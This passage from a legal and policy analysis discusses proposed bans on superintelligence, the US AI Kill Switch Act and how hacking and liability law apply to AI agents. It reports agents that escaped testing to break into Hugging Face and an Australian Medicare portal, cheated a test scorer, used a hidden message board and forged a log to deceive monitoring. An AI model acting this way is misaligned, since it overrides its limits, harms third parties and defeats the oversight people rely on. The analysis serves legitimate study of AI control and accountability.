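It is hard to prove whether a model meets this test. An operator may not find out that she cannot stop a model until she tries, and a model that stops when tested may not stop in an emergency. The Code's word "reliably" also leaves open how often an intervention must succeed. A law based on this test would therefore need to specify who tries to stop the model, under what conditions and how many times.

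### Federal pre-emption

The three state laws could lose much of their force if Congress overrides them. It had not done so by late November 2026, but the FRONTIER Act, a pending bill, would bar new obligations of the kinds that all three impose. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

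SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. The second exception could matter for models that companies adapt for the armed forces, because the government could displace part of the act by contract, without a vote in Congress.

The states have also prepared for an equally strict federal law to replace theirs. California and New York can each designate federal reporting rules at least as demanding as their own, and a developer that follows those rules then complies with the state's. New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois has a similar procedure but also expects equivalent rules on audits and on reducing catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Snow told the August hearing that the federal government had not yet provided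 a nationwide framework for catastrophic AI risk.

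## Bills to ban systems that humans cannot control

Under the three state laws, developers mostly report a loss of control after it has happened. The sponsors of three bills from 2026 want to prevent it. Two would ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as a system that can exceed human abilities or defeat human authority. The third would require large AI companies to keep a working off switch. None had become law by December 2026.

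| | UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | US AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 8 September 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Main rule | Nobody may develop, deploy or operate ASI | Nobody may develop or deploy ASI; other advanced AI must pause | Large companies must be able to shut their systems down |
| Fault standard | Intent or recklessness for development, intent for deployment | Recklessness, at least for prison terms | None |
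| Heaviest penalty | Life imprisonment; for companies, £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher | 20 years in prison; for companies, dissolution | $20 million a day |
| Last reported stage | Introduced, without government support | In committee (early November) | In committee (late August) |

Tom's Guide and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* report what stage the two American bills have reached. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

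### The British definition

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it. *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, ControlAI's full draft from before the bill was introduced, defines an ASI system as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Mondaq (2026) quotes almost the same definition from the bill as introduced.

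This definition doesn't mention intelligence, so a court would not have to compare a machine with a human mind. The definition might cover a system that can only break into military networks and exclude one that proves theorems better than any mathematician.

The definition in Sobel's bill also doesn't require the system to act on its own, so a cyberweapon that obeys a hostile government perfectly could meet it. In his speech to Parliament, however, Sobel described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports. An agent that ignores its developer would fall outside the definition if the police could still shut it down. The cluster agent from the previous section, which hid a calculation from its engineers for two days, falls far short of the threshold.

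### Precursors and recklessness

Nobody can test whether a system would defeat the army by letting it try. The draft therefore also regulates three kinds of "precursor":

- Resources are essential inputs, starting with computing power. The government would designate large suppliers, which would have to record who their customers are and what they use the computing power for.
- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to ASI. The first four are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction.
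- Accelerants are research goals that would make ASI much more likely. The first is AI that does AI research with substantial autonomy.

The manipulation skill is the ability to persuade, manipulate or deceive people into actions that foreseeably cause serious harm, including psychosis and lasting social isolation. The ability must be largely the same whatever the action is. The wellness chatbot, which talks people out of seeing a doctor, would probably not have this skill unless it could also get them to do unrelated things, such as emptying their bank accounts. The skill links manipulation to escape from human control, because a system that can talk people into anything may not need to hack computer systems to escape.

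The draft counts work that aims to materially improve a precursor skill as facilitating ASI, which is a crime. A researcher who deliberately makes a model better at breaking into networks on its own could therefore go to prison for life, even if the model could not defeat a police force. Good intentions are no defence, so a security company that trains such a model to find weaknesses in its clients' systems could also be prosecuted. In practice, this provision would matter far more than the ban on ASI itself.

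The draft also makes it a crime to develop ASI recklessly. Recklessness normally requires awareness of the risk, but the draft uses a broader definition that is close to negligence. A person is reckless if the risk was substantial and they "failed to give due consideration" to it when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have done so.

The draft presumes a substantial risk whenever somebody's work materially improves a precursor skill. If a developer trains a model to write better accounting software and the model also becomes much better at hacking, the prosecution can rely on that presumption even though nobody planned the result. The rest of the case would depend on how the developer reacted to warnings and test results, and on whether it took the precautions the government must prescribe, such as filtering training data. This standard is much better suited than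 the Texas act's intent standard to behaviour that arises in training, but it is harsh for a crime with a life sentence.

The draft requires the government to create a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution does not stop developers from reporting accidents. The scheme would be open to developers who had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. The draft leaves the details to regulations, so developers cannot yet tell how much protection a report would give them.

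The penalty provision for ignoring the prescribed precautions needs redrafting because it refers to the wrong subsection, which covers the minister's duty to review a document.

The bill is unlikely to get far enough for anyone to fix this. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an MP outside the government. Pinsent Masons explains that such bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support this one but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Sobel may achieve more by applying pressure, and counts more than 125 parliamentarians in a coalition for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Sobel also wants the subject on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

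### Whether the American ban covers human-level AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. In between, they seem to have changed its central definition.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from the announcement, defines ASI as a system that can "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in "a broad range" of fields or tasks. The definition also includes any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. This wording covers human-level AI. A system that only matches people is not superintelligent in any ordinary sense, and "a broad range" could mean a few dozen office tasks.

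The sponsors' release on introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". This is an improvement, but it leaves open which humans the AI must exceed. A chatbot may outperform an average adult in law, chemistry and Portuguese and still do worse than a specialist in each. If the comparison is with the average adult, the ban could apply to systems that few people would call superintelligent. A court would rely on the bill's full text, not a press release, but it would still need to know which humans to use for the comparison. The question is not remote. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement.

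The answer determines whether a company faces a permanent ban or a licensing requirement. A human-level system that fell outside the definition would probably still be subject to the bill's pause on advanced AI, and would later need federal approval before deployment.

A system can also qualify as ASI if it has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This criterion resembles the British definition. It avoids the comparison with human minds but would be just as hard to test.

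### Dangerous capabilities, the pause and the penalties

The bill also covers individual capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Casar adds the ability to develop biochemical weapons and to build new AI in place of humans. The sponsors have described the rule in two ways. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, lists systems with such abilities among those the bill would ban, but it also describes a new federal agency that would supervise the removal of the abilities, which implies that the systems would survive.

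Removing a model's ability to resist shutdown may be difficult. A model that can administer a server can usually also disable programs on it, including the one meant to stop the model. Its developer could hardly remove this ability without also removing the ability to administer the server. A rule about propensity, requiring that the model not tend to resist shutdown, would fit better. Most employees could likewise sabotage the fire alarm, and their employer only needs them not to do it.

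The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has set rules for safety and model review. The sponsors' summaries give no end date, so a president could shorten the pause by having weak rules written quickly, or prolong it by leaving the department without rules for years. After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute the affected models, according to Tom's Guide, and the department could order a dangerous system taken off the internet, changed or made inoperable.

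The bill seems to spare an ordinary engineer who follows instructions, because only certain company decision-makers and people outside any company risk prison. The British draft is stricter, since it treats anyone who takes part in the offence as having committed it. An engineer there would have to show that she did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Sanders and Casar justify their 20-year maximum by comparing it with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is reasonable in terms of possible damage, but it is much easier to tell whether somebody has built a nuclear weapon than whether they have built an AI system that humans cannot control.

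The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. The bill does have supporters in the AI industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games.

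### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a more modest bill. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would not forbid any system, but it would require some companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down completely. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that were trained with more than $100 million of computing power and are offered to others.

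They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

1. A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
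4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Three of the four require no harm. The cluster agent clearly meets the third because it forged a log to deceive the monitoring system, although it was doubtful whether the same episode was reportable under California's SB 53. The fourth is broader than its name suggests. A companion chatbot that has learned to keep lonely people talking may be pursuing a goal its developer never intended, even though the developer can switch it off at any time.

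Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Fines would run up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. The government would not have to prove intent or carelessness, because the company's culpability would affect only the size of the fine.

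The bill may not cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, because it excludes anything that happens in red-teaming or "other structured testing", and the break-in began in a test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment, but OpenAI could argue that it was still under way. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the break-in as a reason for the bill, but the bill text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. That may explain the gap, which the sponsors could close by adding one sentence.

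The AI kill switch bill has better political prospects than the ban because it has a sponsor from each party. Mark Beall, whose AI Policy Network supports the bill, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In August, Lieu wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), and very little time now remains.

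ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a similar proposal in Britain, an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. Members of the House of Lords have proposed comparable powers. Mondaq reports that the government has rejected the idea, although the amendments could still go forward in Parliament.

### A duty to keep control and a ban on losing it

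An inspector would check a duty to keep control of a system very differently from a ban on losing control of it. If a developer runs a model on 10,000 machines, an inspector could check the duty by ordering a shutdown and counting the machines still running the model ten minutes later. If there are forty, the shutdown switch doesn't work and the developer is in breach, even though the model has never acted against an instruction.

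Under a ban on losing control, those forty machines alone would not prove a violation. The inspector would have to wait until the model kept working there against an instruction, and then show that this was a loss of control and not an ordinary fault. A ban on ASI is even harder to check, because she would have to find out what the model could do to a police force. If she found no such ability in her tests, the model might lack it, or the tests might have been too weak to reveal it.

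The duty is therefore much easier to enforce, and it can be enforced before anything goes wrong. It also suits companies better than a criminal ban, since a company can repair a faulty switch.

But a switch protects people only if somebody knows when to use it. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. A drill also covers only the machines that the developer knows about, so it would miss a copy of the model on a stolen server. Shutting a model down may be dangerous once hospitals or power companies depend on it, which is why the Kill Switch Act requires the government to consider a fallback to older versions. A switch works worst against a system that can stop people from using it, which is the kind of system the two bans address. A legislature that takes that possibility seriously therefore has reason to want more than a switch.

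### Banning what nobody has built

The main argument for an early ban is that some harm cannot be undone. Legislatures can usually accept the risk of a first accident, because the courts can compensate the victims and lawmakers can then tighten the rules. If an AI system disempowered the government, no court could hear the case and the threat of prison would deter no one. Sobel told Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". If he is right, legislatures have to act before such a system exists.

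A ban could also help developers who would like to slow down but fear losing customers if they stop alone, because it would apply to their competitors in the same country. Sanders's office complains that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have not backed up their promises to pause.

In 2001, before anyone was known to have cloned a human being, Britain made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. That law described a physical act that any doctor would recognise. The ASI bills also ban something in advance, but they define it by level of ability, and a researcher may not know whether her next model will cross the line. In December 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, but that the possibility must be taken seriously (Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Such uncertainty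 is a good reason to prepare, but it does not justify a life sentence.

The British draft reduces the vagueness by having ministers specify precursors and prescribe precautions, but this approach also forbids much more than ASI, as in the security company's case.

A ban would also be hard to verify. Large data centres are hard to hide, so regulators could find the biggest projects through registers of computing power, but these would be less useful if developers could reach the same abilities with fewer machines. The draft therefore relies on inspectors, who could test a model without letting the company watch or keep the questions. This would stop the company from training the model to pass, but inspectors still could not be sure that the model had shown them everything.

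Development could also move abroad. The Cabinet Office used this argument against the kill switch, telling the BBC that blocking access in Britain would not prevent others from developing or misusing such systems elsewhere. The argument is stronger against a ban on development. The British draft covers only activities of which a substantial part takes place in the UK, so a laboratory could avoid the ban by moving its research to another country, and Britain would be exposed to the same system with less influence over it. An American ban would affect more of the leading developers but would still leave out China. The sponsors accept this point, and both bills would commit their governments to seek an international ban. The American bill would also add export controls.

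Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejects the whole approach. According to Gizmodo, he thinks the way to avoid the dangers of superintelligence is to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it". That might prevent one company or government from holding all the power, but it does nothing about the danger the sponsors have in mind, a system that nobody can direct.

### Red lines and the Council of Europe

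Some campaigners have sought an international agreement first. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. The organisers' examples include systems that copy themselves without permission and systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control of them. Banning the second kind would be close to requiring an off switch, so that ban would be among the easier ones to verify. The call has no legal force, and governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement.

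The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, already has a treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU signed it, but it binds only those that ratify it and needs five ratifications to enter into force. The treaty itself bans nothing, but Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This duty covers uses of AI rather than its capabilities, and the treaty largely excludes research on systems that are not yet available. A government that considered a ban on superintelligence and decided against it would comply fully with the treaty.

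## Computer-crime and liability law applied to AI agents

No criminal charge over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had become public by December, although hacking was already a crime. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, considers it certain that a human who knowingly used an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would have committed a crime. The agents did much the same thing, but computer-crime law requires a person who meant to get in, and nobody had asked the agents to do so.

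### Who knew what at OpenAI

In its technical report on the hacking test that led to the break-in, OpenAI attributes most of the agents' activity to an unreleased research model it had trained to be persistent, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's offices. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that shared an unsanctioned message board. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

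OpenAI's report also gives the dates on which its staff noticed that something was wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages and reached the internet against the rules during training | An internal team noticed both around 26 May |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took over an internal software service during a hacking test | On 27 June responders traced an alert to the test, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
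| 5 to 7 July | Lost their access when OpenAI took the service offline | Responders found the takeover and blocked the routes they knew of, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no detection in this period |
| 19 and 20 July | Took over more of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led staff to evidence that their agents had attacked Hugging Face |

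The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on them.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

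The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its basic offence requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded the access they had, and thereby obtained information from a "protected computer", a term that covers nearly every computer connected to the internet. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems without permission and downloaded private code, so the prosecutor's difficulty would be finding a person who intentionally accessed those systems.

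Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the user who gave the agent its task, not Perplexity, as the one who "accesses" the website. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) adds that the court urged caution in extending an anti-hacking statute to new technologies, though claims in contract and tort remain possible.

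In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both developed the agents and gave them their task, so a prosecutor could use the ruling to argue that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers. But Perplexity's users had sent the agent to Amazon, whereas OpenAI's staff had set exercises in a closed environment, where they intended the agents to break into test machines. Unless somebody at OpenAI wanted the agents to go further, nobody intended the access to Hugging Face's computers.

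The agents themselves pursued access. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That would not be a defence for a human hacker, because the basic offence doesn't require an intent to break anything. But a court cannot convict a model, and the usual doctrines of corporate crime would not attribute its aims to OpenAI.

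Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access but not the damage. Morris designed his worm to enter other people's computers but misjudged how fast it would copy itself. OpenAI says its staff never wanted their agents to enter anyone else's computers, which is a real legal difference.

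The act also lets victims sue for damage or loss, usually if the loss is at least $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face's costs of investigating and repairing its systems would count toward that loss. It would have to prove the same intentional access as a prosecutor, but to a lower standard of proof. The act does not allow civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, so Hugging Face could not use it to sue OpenAI merely for building its agents badly.

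### The Computer Misuse Act 1990

Britain's Computer Misuse Act is even more explicit about the defendant's state of mind. If the agents had broken into servers in Manchester, the British courts would have jurisdiction. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the intended access is unauthorised and the person knows this at the time. The intent need not concern any particular computer. An engineer who starts a hacking test causes a computer to perform a function and intends to access data, but she intends to access the test machines, which she has permission to do.

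Both countries have offences that mention recklessness, which might seem to suit a developer who runs a risky test.

| Offence | What the defendant must intend or know | What recklessness is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| US: obtaining information | Intend the access | Nothing |
| US: reckless damage | Intend the access | The damage |
| UK, section 1: unauthorised access | Intend the access and know that it is unauthorised | Nothing |
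| UK, section 3: impairing a computer | Know that the act is unauthorised | The impairment |
| UK, section 3ZA: serious damage | Know that the act is unauthorised | The serious damage |

A hacker who breaks into a network and recklessly wipes a disk has the recklessness these offences require, which concerns the damage. A developer who recklessly lets an agent break in does not, because she was reckless about the break-in itself. Section 3ZA allows a life sentence for a hacker who recklessly endangers lives, but the prosecution must still prove that the hacker knew the act was unauthorised.

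Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap here and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of causing real cyber harm should be an offence. An offence limited to release would not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. To cover it, the offence would have to include running such a system.

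### Whether the warnings change the answer

By 7 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet and take over an internal service. That made another escape quite likely, but a finding of knowledge would require a break-in at a different company to have been practically certain, and it was not. OpenAI now reports that agents in an unrelated training run had used other people's Hugging Face accounts as early as May. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody at OpenAI knew this before July.

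The staff's knowledge was also split among an internal team, the on-call responders and their leaders. In a 1987 case about a bank's duty to report cash transactions, a US appeals court let the jury add up what different employees knew. That approach could help show that OpenAI knew of the risk. It would not establish an intention to enter Hugging Face, because combining what employees knew cannot create an intention that none of them had.

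A prosecutor who argued that OpenAI deliberately avoided learning the truth would usually have to show, in a US court, that the company believed a fact was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, but poor monitoring alone does not meet that test.

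If recklessness about the break-in were enough, the outcome would depend on the date. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue looks the most careless, although that test is known to have compromised only OpenAI's own service. Before the tests resumed on 7 July, OpenAI had revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's developer. A company that tries to fix a danger and fails is usually negligent rather than reckless, unless it knew the fix was inadequate.

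The defence weakens with each new incident. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent allegedly left its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. A jury could more easily find recklessness in this case because the company already knew what such agents might do. However, contacting a public chatbot is a much smaller intrusion and may not count as unauthorised access.

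### Negligence

Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) predicts that civil claims over AI intrusions will rest mostly on negligence, which doesn't require anyone to have intended the intrusion. Hugging Face is not publicly known to have sued. To win a negligence claim against OpenAI, it would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of damage the law compensates.

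Whether OpenAI owed a duty to strangers depends largely on whether it could foresee harm to them. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the blogger seldo cites a May paper, with OpenAI co-authors, on the same hacking test. GPT-5.5 captured 210 targets, but 90 of those did not count because the model had used a weakness other than the assigned one. This is evidence that models depart from the assigned method, but not that they leave the test altogether. OpenAI's own experience in May and June is better evidence that they do.

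A court might decide whether OpenAI was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If there was a 5% chance of a break-in costing $10 million (both figures are invented), a reasonable company would have spent up to $500,000 to prevent it. OpenAI may have needed to spend much less, because it acknowledges that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It could reply that a test of full ability has to run without safeguards. That explains why it removed the filters that block hacking, but a monitor that only alerted staff would not have affected the results.

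Causation is less certain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through a previously unknown flaw, not the one OpenAI had just dealt with, so OpenAI could argue that stopping the June test would have changed nothing. Hugging Face's best answer is that, according to OpenAI's own report, the research model had trained while the unintended message board and internet access were available. If OpenAI had acted on what its team saw in May, the model might not have learned to look for such routes. Proving this would require access to the training records and probably an experiment with a retrained model.

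A claimant must also show damage that the law compensates. Courts generally compensate injury and property damage, but are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses that one stranger causes another. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak nearby but had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face could cite the agents' changes to its servers as property damage. A start-up that lost a customer because it could not reach its models during the repairs would have a much weaker claim. Someone whose data the agents could have taken, but did not, has probably suffered no compensable damage. Hugging Face might recover less than its full costs, because the agents exploited flaws in its software and California reduces damages in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault.

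### The Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, a claimant need not prove fault, but must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and its rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date. The rules expressly cover software, including AI systems, which settles an old dispute about whether software is a product. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

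A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This rule suits AI agents well because the company cannot escape liability by showing that it did not intend the behaviour.

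Suppose a company releases an agent in 2027 that organises files on home computers. Asked to free up some space, it gets into a neighbour's computer over a shared network and deletes her family photographs. She can claim against the manufacturer even though she never bought the agent. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and test results, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the agent was defective in any of three situations:

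- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The agent breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The damage results from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

An agent that tidies up the wrong person's computer has obviously malfunctioned. In less obvious cases, the court must still presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that whichever she cannot fully prove is at least likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless national law excludes this defence. The defence will become harder to use in escape cases as developers publish more reports of escapes.

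Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and it excludes any data used professionally, even if the owner also uses them privately. If the neighbour were a photographer and had sold the deleted pictures, she could not claim for them. Purely financial loss or a breach of privacy does not trigger liability by itself, so a copied medical file might give its owner a claim under the GDPR but not under the directive. The directive also does not cover the internal research model, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service.

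The directive is more useful to victims of manipulation. It compensates death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health, and sets no threshold of significant harm. If the wellness chatbot from earlier sections reached the EU market in January 2027, the user who had a heart attack could argue that talking people with chest pain out of seeing a doctor makes a health product defective. He would not have to prove that anyone at the company knew the chatbot did this.

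A business harmed by an AI agent has to rely on contract or on national rules about fault. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, including those by companies, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's review of its agents' behaviour also found an intrusion in Australia. On 18 June an agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent got around blocks on a government statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. OpenAI said the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively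 minor".

The government was angrier about the delay. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. The agent's actions went unnoticed for 54 days, until OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August. The company took another 30 days to tell the government, by email to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

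Australia set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with its signals intelligence agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries within the government too. TechRadar reports that ministers threatened legal consequences. But a prosecution would be difficult, because Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data also requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI sent this agent onto the internet, unlike those in the Hugging Face test, but apparently did so to look up public figures.

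### Inquiries and lawsuits in the United States

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion into its systems to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Later that month an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed a wider inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

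The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed the first known lawsuit over the breach on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. The agents never entered the group's own computers, so it argues that it was harmed by diverting staff and money to explain the incident to regulators and the public (ABC News, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in a 2023 unfair competition case. The group may find it harder to show a loss, since explaining the dangers of technology seems close to its normal work. OpenAI calls the suit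 "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. It brings claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. Neither requires the state to show that anyone intended the agents to enter Hugging Face or that a particular victim lost money.

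Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can rely partly on OpenAI's public assurances about secure testing, much as the eight states suing over ChatGPT do. The facts fit public nuisance less well, because the state has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, and so far the known damage has fallen on a few organisations. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court also required proof that manufacturers actually knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint. That may be why the complaint stresses what OpenAI knew.

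According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Not all of these were attacks on outsiders. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalty would be $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. The state could ask the court to count misleading statements too. It also seeks OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and an order to change its practices.

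Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). As of December 2026, no court had ruled on either suit and no settlement was public.

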